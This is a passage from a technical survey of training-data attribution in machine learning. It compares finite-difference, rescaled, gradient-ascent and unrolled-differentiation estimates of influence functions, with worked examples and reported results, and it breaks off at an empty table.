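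Repeating the measurement with half the step helps tell these cases apart. The change in test loss roughly halves if the response is smooth, but stays near 0.5 if there is a jump close to zero. Noise doesn't shrink either, but its sign varies from one pair of runs to the next. No published experiment appears to have tried a range of step sizes on single examples in a deep network.

### The jackknife

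Statisticians have used finite steps of this kind since 1949. The jackknife recomputes a statistic n times, leaving out one observation each time, to estimate the statistic's bias or variance. In *Asymptotic equivalence of the jackknife and infinitesimal jackknife variance estimators*, Gottlieb defines it through "pseudovalues". If Tₙ is the statistic on all the data and T₍ᵢ₎ is the statistic without observation i, the pseudovalue is

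nTₙ − (n − 1)T₍ᵢ₎ = Tₙ + (n − 1)(Tₙ − T₍ᵢ₎)

The last term is a difference quotient for removing one observation. It multiplies by n − 1, whereas the backward difference with h = 1/n multiplies by n, because the jackknife rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. On that scale, removal is a step of −1/(n − 1). In the five-number example, the quotient for the number 10 is 4 × (4 − 2.5) = 6, which equals the derivative, while the backward difference gives 7.5. The size of the truncation error therefore depends partly on how we measure the change in weight.

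The infinitesimal jackknife is the limit as the step goes to zero. It replaces the quotient with the influence function and estimates the variance as the average squared influence. For the five numbers, it gives 50/5 = 10, while the ordinary jackknife gives 50/4 = 12.5. Gottlieb proves that the gap between the two estimates vanishes as n grows for smooth functions of the mean and for some trimmed averages. The proof requires a first derivative that does not change too abruptly, but no second derivative.

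A step of about 1/n works well for a statistic such as a mean. Recomputing the statistic on the same data gives the same number, so dividing by a small step has no training noise to magnify.

Even without noise, the smallest step can fail if the statistic is not smooth. For a sample with an even number of observations, removing any one of them moves the median to one of the two middle values. The jackknife's variance estimate is (n − 1)/4 times the squared gap between those two values. This gap varies randomly between samples, and the variation doesn't average out in larger datasets. For large samples from a distribution with a smooth density, the estimate is on average twice the true variance, yet in about half of samples it is less than half the true variance.

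The delete-d jackknife removes d observations at a time. Its variance estimate for the median and other quantiles converges to the right answer if d grows faster than √n and the number of remaining observations also grows without limit. At a fine scale, the median responds to removals in irregular jumps, and a larger step spans many of them. For n = 50,000, d would have to be well above √n ≈ 224, which is a step of more than 0.004. However, the method averages over many groups to estimate the variance of a statistic, so it does not give an influence for each observation.

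Jiao, Han and Weissman (2018), in *Bias Correction with Jackknife, Bootstrap, and Taylor Series*, found a similar problem with using the jackknife to correct bias. They studied estimates of a function of a coin's probability of heads. The correction combines estimates from two sample sizes and can be written as a finite difference between them. The delete-one version uses sizes n and n − 1 and multiplies the two estimates by n and −(n − 1), so the effect of any irregularity in the function grows with n. In the worst case, the variance is at least n²/e. With sizes n and n/2, the multipliers are 2 and −1 for any n. If the function has at least four bounded derivatives, the delete-one version doesn't have this problem, and its bias falls as 1/n².

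### Two step sizes in causal inference

*Data-Driven Influence Functions for Optimization-Based Causal Inference* (Jordan, Wang and Zhou, 2022) uses finite differences to avoid deriving influence functions by hand. Its influence functions describe how an estimate, such as the average outcome if everyone received a treatment, responds to a change in the distribution of the data. The method starts with an estimated probability distribution, moves a small share ε of the probability to one observation, recomputes the estimate, and divides the change by ε.

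With continuous data, we must choose a smoothing width λ as well as the step size ε. Probability concentrated at a single point has no density, so the method spreads it over a small region of width λ. For the average outcome, Jordan and colleagues show that the finite difference matches the known influence function up to errors of order ε from the step and λ^β from the smoothing, where β measures how smooth the underlying functions are.

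A narrower region reduces the smoothing error but makes the added density taller. With d variables, the disturbance to the fitted functions grows as ελ^(−d/2), so ε has to shrink faster than λ^(d/2). For the estimator to keep its statistical guarantees, λ^β must also shrink faster than 1/√n.

This rough example ignores constants. If n = 10,000, β = 2, and the errors in the estimated functions and densities shrink as n^(−1/4), then λ must be below 0.1. With four variables, ε must be below about 0.001, and with ten, below about 0.000001. An earlier general bound contained λ^(−d) instead of λ^(−d/2) and would have required far smaller steps.

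The method can use such tiny steps because it recomputes the estimate from a fixed distribution, so the only noise is rounding error. If a network were retrained with a weight change of 0.000001, the measured change would usually be just noise.

### Removing a group as a larger step

Removing several examples together is another way to take a larger step. Suppose we add ε times the average loss of a group of k examples to the training objective. Removing the group is then a step of ε = −k/n, and the derivative at zero is the average of the k individual influence functions. If the training noise does not depend on k, the noise in the quotient is √2σn/k. In the example with 50,000 training examples, removing 2,660 of them would reduce the noise from 707 to 0.27. This avoids giving any example an unusual weight, as adding 0.053 to a single weight would, but it measures only the group's average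 influence.

The truncation error grows with the size of the group removed. When a model estimates a mean, removing a fraction α of the data has 1/(1 − α) times the effect that the influence function predicts. The true effect is about 1% larger than predicted when 1% of the data is removed, and about 33% larger when 25% is removed.

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues measured this error in logistic regression. On each of five datasets, including hospital readmissions, spam and MNIST, they removed 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. They chose groups whose examples should affect the model in similar ways, such as examples with similar features or large influences of the same sign. The predicted and actual effects had Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, even though the predictions were often far too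 small.

The ranking also held for groups that occur naturally. On a language task with about 393,000 examples written by crowdworkers, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing one worker's examples was 0.77 to 0.86. The most prolific worker had written 35,000 examples, which made the model worse overall according to the influence estimate. Retraining without them confirmed this.

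These high correlations are not guaranteed. Koh, Ang and colleagues constructed data on which the influence estimate and a more accurate estimate, which updates the Hessian, had opposite signs. They also showed that when the removed group consists of copies of a single example, the more accurate estimate equals the influence estimate multiplied by a factor that depends on the example. The factor is large when few of the remaining examples constrain the model in the same direction, so the two estimates can rank groups with different factors in different orders.

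Group predictions have done much worse in deep networks. In preliminary tests by Basu and colleagues, the estimates for Iris were accurate for small groups but poor for large ones. For a ResNet-18 with weight decay, the correlations across group sizes ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100. Truncation error would produce the Iris pattern. The ResNet-18 results are harder to explain by a poor choice of step size, because no group size gave a good correlation. Noise may have hidden the effects of small groups while nonlinearity made the predictions for large ones inaccurate, or the influence estimates themselves may have been poor.

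Basu and colleagues suggest that group removal could provide a more reliable test on ImageNet, but the larger step weakens that suggestion. Although removing a group would make the measured effects easier to detect, a mismatch with the influence estimates could then come from the size of the step.

Bae and colleagues measured a linearisation error that grew as they removed more data. This is mainly truncation error, because it excludes differences caused by unfinished training or a new initialisation. The warm-start gap also grew, so removing a larger group can cause both more curvature and more jumps in the model's response.

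Epifano and colleagues point out that removing one example changes its weight in the training loss by about 0.0066 on Iris but only about 0.000016 on MNIST. They suggest that a first-order approximation may lack the resolution to predict such small effects, and recommend using higher-order approximations and groups of examples. But if the response is smooth, a smaller step makes a first-order approximation more accurate. It also makes the measurement noisier. With the same noise in the test loss, the finite-difference quotient is about 400 times noisier on MNIST than on Iris. Larger groups would reduce this noise, but higher-order terms for single examples would not.

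### Rescaled influence functions

In convex models, one can correct much of the truncation error without retraining. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) estimate the effect of removing each example using the Hessian computed without that example. To predict the effect of removing a group, they add up the estimates for its members. The estimate for a single example is the "finite influence function" of Lyu and colleagues at h = −1/n.

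In linear and logistic regression, the new estimate is the ordinary one multiplied by

1 / (1 − ℓ)

where ℓ is the example's leverage. In a model with one parameter, the leverage is the example's share of the total curvature. In the five-number example it is 1/5 for every number, so the factor is 1.25, which makes the predictions exact.

Because the factor is never below 1, ordinary influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removal. If examples have similar leverage, the factor hardly affects their ranking, which would explain the high correlations that Koh, Ang and colleagues found. If leverage varies, the ranking can change. An example with an estimated effect of 1.0 and a leverage of 0.1 has a rescaled effect of 1.1, while one with an estimated effect of 0.8 and a leverage of 0.5 has a rescaled effect of 1.6.

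Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method with logistic regression on image, text and audio data, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The rescaled estimates were much closer to the results of retraining than the ordinary estimates were. The ordinary estimates ranked groups of examples least accurately when the model classified images as cats or dogs, using 9,600 training images and 2,048 features. They misordered the groups because groups chosen in different ways had very different leverage, but the rescaled estimates remained accurate. The two methods agreed under strong regularisation, because removing examples then barely changed the Hessian.

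Adding up single-example corrections ignores how group members affect one another's leverage. If we remove both 4 and 10 from the five numbers, the mean falls by 2, from 4 to 2. The ordinary estimate gives a fall of only 1.2, and the rescaled estimate gives 1.5. With many parameters, different examples tend to supply curvature in different directions, so the interaction matters less. In a simplified linear regression with d parameters, Rubinstein and Hopkins find that the sum is accurate for groups much smaller than about n/√d. As a rough guide for the cat and dog data, that limit is about 212 images, or 2% of the training set.

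Like Lyu and colleagues' formula, the correction does not account for changes in curvature as the parameters move, and it cannot predict jumps between minima. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested only logistic regression, where the loss is convex and such jumps cannot occur.

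## Finite differences of gradients and of training losses

A finite difference in an example's weight takes at least one new training run per example. Researchers can avoid most of that computation by moving the trained parameters directly. The difference between two gradients gives the Hessian-vector products that the influence formula needs. The difference between two training losses can show how strongly a training example and a test example affect each other.

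### Hessian-vector products from two gradients

The Hessian describes how the gradient changes when the parameters move. To estimate Hv, we can therefore move the parameters a small distance r along v and measure the gradient again:

Hv ≈ [∇J(θ + rv) − ∇J(θ)] / r

Conjugate gradient and LiSSA can use this estimate in place of an exact product. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) uses it in a method that adds up an example's influence over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

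The estimate is exact only if the loss is quadratic along v. For the earlier loss μθ²/2 + θ⁴/4, the gradient is μθ + θ³, so at θ = 0 the estimated curvature is μ + r². With μ = 0.01, a step of r = 0.01 gives 0.0101, but r = 0.1 gives 0.02. The larger step reduces the inverse curvature from its true value of 100 to 50, as damping of 0.01 would.

Pearlmutter's method has no step size and no truncation error. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) dates it to 1994. Along with each number in the gradient calculation, the method computes the rate at which that number changes along v. For a product ab, the rate is a′b + ab′, where a′ and b′ are the rates for a and b. The rates for the gradient's entries are the entries of Hv. In the example, the gradient μθ + θ³ changes at the rate μ + 3θ², which is exactly 0.01 at θ = 0.

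Exact Hessian-vector products are already fast to compute, so approximating them with the difference of two gradients saves little time, but it works with ordinary training software. Granziol and Juarev use this method for language models too large for one GPU, where standard routines for exact products would require the GPUs to exchange all their parameters. With finite differences, each GPU shifts its own share of the parameters and runs two normal gradient calculations.

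Neither method corrects the influence function itself. Even an exact Hessian-vector product is still used to compute a derivative at ε = 0, with the same errors from bends and jumps in the response function, unfinished training, and flat or negative curvature. Granziol and Juarev found extremely large negative Hessian eigenvalues when they estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on Wikipedia text. They call this result only indicative because they don't know what data the model was trained on.

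### Rounding error

Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. Adding 0.00005 to a weight of that size leaves it unchanged, while adding 0.0001 changes it by 0.00012. So if r is too small, many weights do not change at all.

The gradients have rounding errors too, and dividing by r magnifies them. Granziol and Juarev use the central difference, with gradients at θ + rv and θ − rv. For a v of length 1, they bound the error by

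Cr²/6 + (a constant) × u‖∇J‖/r

Here u is the relative precision of the number format, and C measures the third derivative of the gradient along v. The best step r is proportional to the cube root of u. For float32, the suggested step is 0.001 to 0.01, with an expected error of about 0.00001. For bfloat16, the suggested step is about 0.1, with an expected error of about 0.01, which would hide a curvature of 0.001 and could make it look negative.

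The bound does not include error from rounding the parameters. If v is spread evenly over 160 million parameters, a step of r = 0.1 changes each one by only 0.000008. In bfloat16, rounding would erase this change in weights near 0.02, so the shifted parameters need a more precise format even if the gradients do not.

Granziol and Juarev tried a range of step sizes r on Pythia-160M, a small language model. For r between 0.0001 and 0.001, a few large eigenvalues stood out from the rest. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, the eigenvalues looked like those of a random matrix. The upper end of their suggested range for float32 was therefore too large for this model.

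Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, found the same pattern in bfloat16 on GPT-2 Large. They took finite differences of next-token log-probabilities, rather than of gradients, and compared them with exact derivatives from automatic differentiation. The estimates were inaccurate at the smallest steps because of rounding and at the largest because of truncation, but good over a range in between. They measured only the angle between the two sets of results, so their test does not detect errors in overall size. They recommend tuning the step size on each model, because the best value depends heavily on the model's size and numerical precision.

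Finite differences of losses amplify rounding errors more than finite differences of gradients do. *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (2025) describes a formula that estimates one entry of the Hessian by combining four loss values and dividing by r², and calls it simple but not robust. With r = 0.001, a rounding error of 0.0000001 in a loss becomes an error of 0.1 in the entry. The same error in a gradient becomes only 0.0001, because the gradient formula divides by r instead of r².

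Rounding also complicates a test of K-FAC and EK-FAC's assumption that each layer's curvature can be treated separately. Granziol and Juarev computed Hv for random directions v, with and without the interactions between layers. In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, leaving out the interactions caused an average error of 94%, while estimating Hv as zero would give an error of 100%. Some of the 94% could come from rounding in the finite differences. The test is also harsh, because a random v changes the weights in all 28 layers at once and the neglected interactions add up. The test does not show how much these interactions matter for H⁻¹q.

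### Swapping the test and training examples

Finite differences of training losses rely on a symmetry in the influence formula, −qᵀH⁻¹g, where q is the test gradient and g is the gradient on the training example z. The Hessian is symmetric, because the order in which we take two derivatives does not matter, and the inverse of a symmetric matrix is symmetric too. Therefore

−qᵀH⁻¹g = −gᵀH⁻¹q

The right-hand side corresponds to a different experiment, in which we add the test example to the training objective with weight ε. The parameters then move at the rate −H⁻¹q, and the loss on z changes at the rate −gᵀH⁻¹q. We can therefore get the influence of every training example from one training run that includes the test example, by measuring each training loss before and after.

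The symmetry is exact only for derivatives. The table compares the derivative with two quotients in the five-number model with a test value of 3. One quotient comes from adding 0.2 to the training number's weight, and the other comes from adding the test value with a weight of 0.2.

| Training number | Derivative | Reweighting the training number | Adding the test value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1.88 | −2.43 |
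| 2 | −2 | −1.39 | −1.60 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | +0.07 |
| 10 | +6 | +7.50 | +5.07 |

In this model, adding the test value with any positive weight ranks the examples in the same order as the derivative, although the values differ. If the mean moves by δ, the loss on z changes by (4 − z)δ + δ²/2, and the δ²/2 term is the same for every z. In a neural network, the second-order term would depend on the curvature of each example's loss, so a large step could change the ranking.

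### Testing the symmetry by retraining

Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, tested whether the symmetry holds when models are actually retrained. They measured how removing training data changes the test loss and how adding test data changes the training loss, then correlated the two changes.

In their low-noise setting, they trained a logistic regression with a deterministic algorithm and compared single examples, using the ten test images with the highest loss. In their noisy setting, they trained a small convolutional network by stochastic gradient descent. Single examples had effects too small to measure, even after averaging over runs, so they compared 30 groups of training images. They mislabeled half of all the training images, with the share of mislabeled images rising evenly across the groups from 0% to 100%.

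| Setting | Correlation | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise, single examples | Pearson | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.967 |
| Low noise, single examples | Spearman | 0.903 | 0.727 | 0.807 |
| Noisy, groups | Pearson | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.855 |
| Noisy, groups | Spearman | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.885 |

The low-noise result confirms the derivation where its assumptions hold. Ko and colleagues attribute the lower Spearman correlations to the many examples with nearly equal influence, whose order changes easily.

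The result with noisy labels is weaker evidence than its correlations suggest. Mislabelled images raise the test loss, and adding correctly labelled test images raises the loss on mislabelled ones, so both measures follow the share of wrong labels in a group. They would correlate even if they disagreed about every correctly labelled image. The correlation also depended on the set-up. On CIFAR-10, the Pearson correlation fell to 0.69 with only 50 test images, and to 0.75 when 20% of the labels were wrong instead of half.

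### A gradient step leaves out the curvature

Retraining with each test example is still slow, so practical methods take a few gradient steps on the test example alone. One step with learning rate η moves the parameters by −ηq. To first order, the loss on z then changes by

−η gᵀq

This is the gradient product again, without the inverse Hessian. Suppose the curvatures are 1 and 0.001, the test gradient is (1, 1), and two training examples have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1). The gradient products are 2 and 1, so the first example ranks higher. With the inverse Hessian, the values are 2 and 1,000, so the second ranks higher.

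The inverse Hessian appears only if the objective includes the training loss. As the test example's gradient moves the parameters away from the minimum, the training loss's gradient opposes the movement, most weakly in flat directions. This opposition is absent when the steps use the test example alone. Taking more of those steps introduces the Hessian of the test loss, not the Hessian of the training loss.

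Ko and colleagues argue that a few training steps on the test example approximate retraining with it included. They drop the second-order term of the training loss, which removes the curvature correction. At the new minimum, the dropped term is half the size of the term they keep, and without it the objective is linear and has no minimum.

### Ranking training examples by gradient ascent

Forward-INF, a method by Ko and colleagues, takes a few steps of gradient ascent to raise the loss on the test example. It then ranks the training examples by how much their losses rise. The method computes gradients only for the test example and runs two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) for each training example. On one vision transformer, computing a gradient took up to 10.9 times as long and 5.4 times as much memory as a forward pass.

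They prefer ascent because a trained model often has a small gradient on test examples that resemble its training data, so descent would barely change the losses. In their experiments, though, ascent and descent worked about equally well. They used two steps at a learning rate of 0.01 for the small convolutional network and three steps at 0.00001 for an image generator. On the groups of mislabelled images, Forward-INF's scores had Pearson correlations of 0.91 to 0.995 with the results of retraining with the test images added.

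One experiment tested whether Forward-INF could detect data leakage by finding a copy of a test image in the training set. It ranked the copy first in 100% of cases for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, taking 0.3 minutes per test image, and in 95% of cases for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, taking 1.5 minutes. On CIFAR-10, influence functions computed with LiSSA found at most 45% of the copies, and TracIn, which adds up gradient products over several checkpoints, found at most 6%.

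The influence functions probably failed because of the LiSSA solver. Their success rate on CIFAR-10 was 45% with 1,000 iterations and zero with 10,000. Ko and colleagues suggest that errors built up as the solver ran.

Forward-INF's success probably depends on steps large enough for the straight-line approximation to fail. With tiny steps, it would rank examples by their gradient product, as TracIn does with a single checkpoint, provided both used the final model and all its parameters. But TracIn with one checkpoint found only 2% of the copies on CIFAR-10. A network that fits an image well has almost no gradient on it, so the copy's gradient product is small. Several steps of ascent on that image can still raise its own loss more than any other image's.

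Finding a copy is also easier than predicting the effect of removing an example. The gap was smaller when the task was to find the training sentences that state the same fact as a test query, which is harder than finding a copy. Forward-INF had a mean reciprocal rank (a score that is 1 if the first result is always correct) of 0.21, compared with 0.17 for TracIn. Both methods had the same time limit, and Forward-INF could check about four times as many sentences per minute.

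Ko and colleagues used held-out images with known copies to choose the learning rate and number of steps. In their sensitivity test, accuracy stayed at 100% as they varied the number of these images from 25 to 150, but they did not vary the number of steps.

### Moving the model in both directions

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) introduce DABGO in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. The test example is a text that the trained model has generated. DABGO takes ten gradient ascent steps from the trained model to produce one new model, and ten descent steps from the same starting point to produce another, all with a learning rate of 0.0001. It then scores each training passage by the absolute difference between its losses under the two new models.

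This resembles a central difference. If the two models lie at equal distances on either side of the original, the second-order terms cancel, including the δ²/2 in the five-number example. After several steps the distances are no longer equal, because gradients tend to grow during ascent and shrink during descent, so the terms cancel only partly. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a high score can mean that a passage made the text either more or less likely.

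DABGO includes a rough curvature correction. It divides each parameter's gradient by that parameter's average squared gradient on the training data. These averages form a diagonal approximation to the Fisher information matrix. The correction shrinks the updates to parameters that matter more for fitting the training data, but ignores interactions between parameters.

Berdoz and colleagues trained two GPT-2-style models from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on books from Project Gutenberg. To test a ranking, they took one gradient step on the top-ranked passages and measured the absolute change in the probability of the generated text. The table gives the average change in percent. Gecko compares passages by their text embeddings, and TrackStar compares compressed gradients.

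| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 keyword search | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

DABGO did best for the top 20 passages on both datasets, but keyword search came close on Wikipedia and beat it for the single top passage. The test also favours DABGO's approach because it is nearly the same method run in reverse. The gradient product is symmetric, so a small step on a training passage changes the generated text's loss by as much as the same step on the text changes the passage's loss.

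As a more independent check, Berdoz and colleagues removed each method's top 20, 50 or 100 passages for a generated text, at most 0.6% of the Gutenberg data, and retrained the model from scratch. They did this for four generated texts. The loss on the generated text was consistently higher after removing DABGO's passages than after removing those chosen by the other methods, though four texts are too few to say how general this is.

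They kept the number of steps and the learning rate fixed, but comparing descent with ascent gives some indication of how much the size of the step matters. On Wikipedia, the top three passages scored 22.5 with descent alone, 83.4 with ascent alone and 101.2 with both. For very small steps, all three versions would produce the same ranking, so the large gap suggests that ten steps take the model well outside the range where its losses change linearly.

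### Adding the curvature back

Moving the parameters along v = H⁻¹q instead of q keeps the inverse Hessian in the estimate. The quotient [L(z, θ + rv) − L(z, θ)]/r then approaches gᵀH⁻¹q, the influence with its sign reversed, as r shrinks. Each training example needs two forward passes instead of a gradient.

*ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this to select fine-tuning data for language models. It estimates gradients from changes in loss along random directions instead of computing them exactly. Its error bound has separate terms for the solver, changes in curvature and the finite difference. The finite-difference term grows with r and with the squared length of v. Flat directions make v long, so they require a smaller r.

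They also tested the step size directly. They selected 10,000 of 200,000 examples, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on them, and measured its score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The model scored 62.4 when fine-tuned on a random selection.

| Curvature correction | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.1 | 56.0 |
| Diagonal | 62.4 | 69.4 | 65.2 |
| Block by block | 59.3 | 69.4 | 64.1 |
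| Iterative solver | 65.2 | 70.6 | 61.0 |

The middle step was best for all four versions, which is the pattern rounding and truncation would produce. The calculations used bfloat16, and He and colleagues limited the length of the iterative solver's v to 0.05, so with r = 0.001 the parameters moved by at most 0.00005 in total. However, r also set the step for the random-direction gradients, so the test does not show which finite difference caused the lower scores. Some of the variation is noise, since the diagonal version with r = 0.001 scored 62.4 here but 66.4 in the main results.

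The scores matched those from exact gradients poorly. Only 16% to 27% of the 10,000 examples chosen with estimated gradients were also chosen with exact gradients, compared with 5% expected by chance. He and colleagues used 30 random directions per test example, about 35,000 in all for SQuAD. According to their analysis, the error in the averaged gradient can exceed the gradient itself if the model has more trainable parameters than the total number of directions. Fine-tuning on either selection still gave similar results, so success at selecting data is weak evidence that a method has estimated the influence function accurately.

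## Derivatives of whole training runs and of averages over models

A larger finite-difference step evens out irregularities in the response function. The alternative is to keep the step infinitesimal and differentiate a quantity that varies more smoothly than the location of a minimum, since the minimum of a non-convex loss can jump when an example's weight changes slightly. One such quantity is the parameters after 1,000 gradient steps from a fixed start, which vary smoothly with the weight if each gradient step is a smooth function of its inputs. An average over many training runs can also vary smoothly, even if single runs jump.

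### The recursion for a weight change

If the initial parameters, learning rates and batches are fixed, training is a fixed sequence of updates. Raising the weight of z by ε directly changes only the updates whose batch contains z. Let θₜ be the parameters after t steps and rₜ their derivative dθₜ/dε at ε = 0. For stochastic gradient descent, the earlier recursion for the difference between two runs, divided by ε and with the batches written out, becomes

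rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ) rₜ − ηₜcₜgₜ

Here Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch loss and gₜ is the gradient for z, both at θₜ. The factor cₜ is n/B if the batch of B examples contains z, and 0 otherwise. The starting point does not depend on the weight, so r₀ = 0. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the same recursion with the opposite sign. Researchers call this approach unrolled differentiation.

The recursion needs neither a Hessian inverse nor a final gradient of zero. The table shows the difference this makes for quadratic losses with g = 1, after 1,000 full-batch steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

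| Curvature | Influence formula | Derivative of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.001 | −1000 | −95 |
| 0 | none | −100 |
| −0.005 | +200 | −130 |

The last column is the exact response of the run. With negative curvature, the influence formula gets even the sign wrong.

A derivative can exist and still be a poor predictor of what happens when an example is removed. Suppose training on the double-well loss (θ² − 1)²/4 starts exactly on the hump at θ = 0 and runs for 100 steps at the same learning rate. The recursion gives a derivative of −13,780, which predicts that removing one of 1,000 examples will move θ by +13.8. The actual move is about +1, because θ settles in the right-hand valley.

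### Running the calculation backwards

The recursion can run alongside training, with one vector rₜ for each training example of interest. The result applies to any number of test examples. To get the influence of every training example on one test example, it is better to work backwards from the test gradient q:

p_T = q, pₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ) pₜ₊₁

dT/dε = −Σₜ ηₜcₜ gₜᵀpₜ₊₁

T is the number of steps in p_T and in the limit of the sum, but the test loss in dT/dε. The vectors pₜ do not depend on z, so those computed in a single backward pass can be used for all the training examples.

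The difficulty is that the backward pass needs the parameters from every step in reverse order, and storing them all takes too much memory for a large model. As far as Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, knew, nobody had applied exact unrolling to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their approximate method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient, Hessian and learning rate as constant within each one. For a segment of K steps, it replaces the factor 1/σ for a direction of curvature σ with

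(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

Each later segment multiplies the effect by exp(−ηKσ). After 100 more steps at a learning rate of 0.1, almost none of the effect remains in a direction with curvature 1, but 99% remains in one with curvature 0.001. With a single segment, SOURCE is close to an ordinary influence function with damping of 1/(ηK).

When each method used a single trained model to compute its scores, SOURCE had a higher linear datamodelling score (LDS) than the other methods on every task. It did especially well on networks trained for only three epochs and on networks trained on two datasets in sequence. When there are two datasets, SOURCE can isolate the influence of data from the first stage, whereas influence functions have to pool the two datasets.

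### Exact derivatives for large models

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, made the exact backward pass practical with the REPLAY algorithm. It saves only a few states and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of training, which works because the run is deterministic. REPLAY splits the run into k segments, saves the state at the start of each, and then does the same within each segment, starting from the last. For a run of T steps, it stores about k logₖT states and takes 1 + logₖT times as much computation as training. With T = 10,000 and k = 10, that is about 40 stored states and five times the computation.

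In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used REPLAY to compute the influence of every training example on a test loss. They removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same initial parameters and data order, and compared the resulting test losses with those predicted from the influences. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions. The best existing method scored 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and no existing method did better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the measured losses in absolute size.

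Fixing the seed removes the noise of retraining, but it also changes the quantity being predicted. MAGIC predicts how one particular model would have turned out, while the other methods are meant to predict the average over new training runs, so part of the gap between them comes from this difference in target. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds when the average is the target.

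The scores fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, which is again truncation error. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports the same decline over ten seeds of a ResNet-9. MAGIC scored 0.909 with 1% of the CIFAR-10 images removed and 0.778 with 5% removed. On a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, it scored above 0.995 at both percentages. That model started from a pre-trained checkpoint, which probably makes its response to removing data closer to linear.

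### Testing whether a training run has a usable derivative

MAGIC's accuracy seems to conflict with Schioppa and colleagues' experiments, in which influence estimates soon stopped being predictive even though every random number was fixed. One difference is that Ilyas and Engstrom chose training procedures that respond smoothly to changes in the data. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training, the derivatives were often infinite and generally unhelpful.

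They therefore proposed a test called metasmoothness, which compares two neighbouring finite differences. For a weight change h, it is

S(h) = |[T(2h) − T(h)]/h − [T(h) − T(0)]/h| / h

This simplifies to |T(2h) − 2T(h) + T(0)|/h², the absolute value of the second-order difference that also helps to choose a step size. Computing S(h) takes three training runs and does not use the computed derivative, so errors in REPLAY cannot affect it. If the response is smooth, S(h) approaches |T″| as h shrinks. If the test loss jumps by 0.5 between 0 and h and is otherwise flat, S(h) is 0.5/h², or 500,000 for h = 0.001.

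A value such as 200 is hard to interpret, and it depends on which test loss we measure. For their experiments, Engstrom and colleagues used a version that compares the directions in which the parameters move:

Ŝ = Σⱼ wⱼ · sign[θⱼ(h) − θⱼ(0)] · sign[θⱼ(2h) − θⱼ(h)]

The weight wⱼ is parameter j's share of the total absolute change in the parameters between 0 and 2h, so Ŝ lies between −1 and 1. Suppose one parameter has the values 0, 1 and 3 at 0, h and 2h, and another has the values 0, 2 and 1. The first keeps its direction and has a weight of 3/4, while the second reverses and has a weight of 1/4, so Ŝ is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5.

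This version ignores the size of each movement, so it can miss a jump. In the double-well example, the global minimum goes from 1 to −1.0005 to −1.001 as ε goes from 0 to 0.001 to 0.002. Both movements are negative, so Ŝ has its best possible value of 1. The first formula gives two million when applied to θ instead of T.

Engstrom and colleagues measured Ŝ for many ways of training a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. Three changes consistently improved it:

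- making the network wider
- placing batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values across a batch, before the activation function instead of after it
- scaling down the network's final outputs

Batch size also affected smoothness. The smoothest set-ups lost only a little accuracy, and their derivatives were much more useful for changing the training data to raise the validation loss. However, these tests changed the pixels of 1,000 training images rather than the weights of examples, and each test used only one random direction.

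Ilyas and Engstrom found a simpler remedy. They train normally for a few hundred steps and differentiate only the rest of the run, so the derivative leaves out the influence of data in those early steps.

### Where the remaining error comes from

Methods that follow the training run can still be inaccurate if their recursion does not match the optimiser. Deng, Hu and colleagues studied models trained with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026). AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Removing an example changes both averages, which affects later steps. An established method, SGD-influence, omits this effect because it assumes plain stochastic gradient descent. Deng and colleagues derived AdamW-influence, which also tracks the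 derivatives of the two averages.

They removed one example from one training step, repeated the rest of the run unchanged, and measured the effect on a validation loss. The table gives the Spearman correlations between these effects and the estimates, for the highest and lowest learning rates in each setting.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
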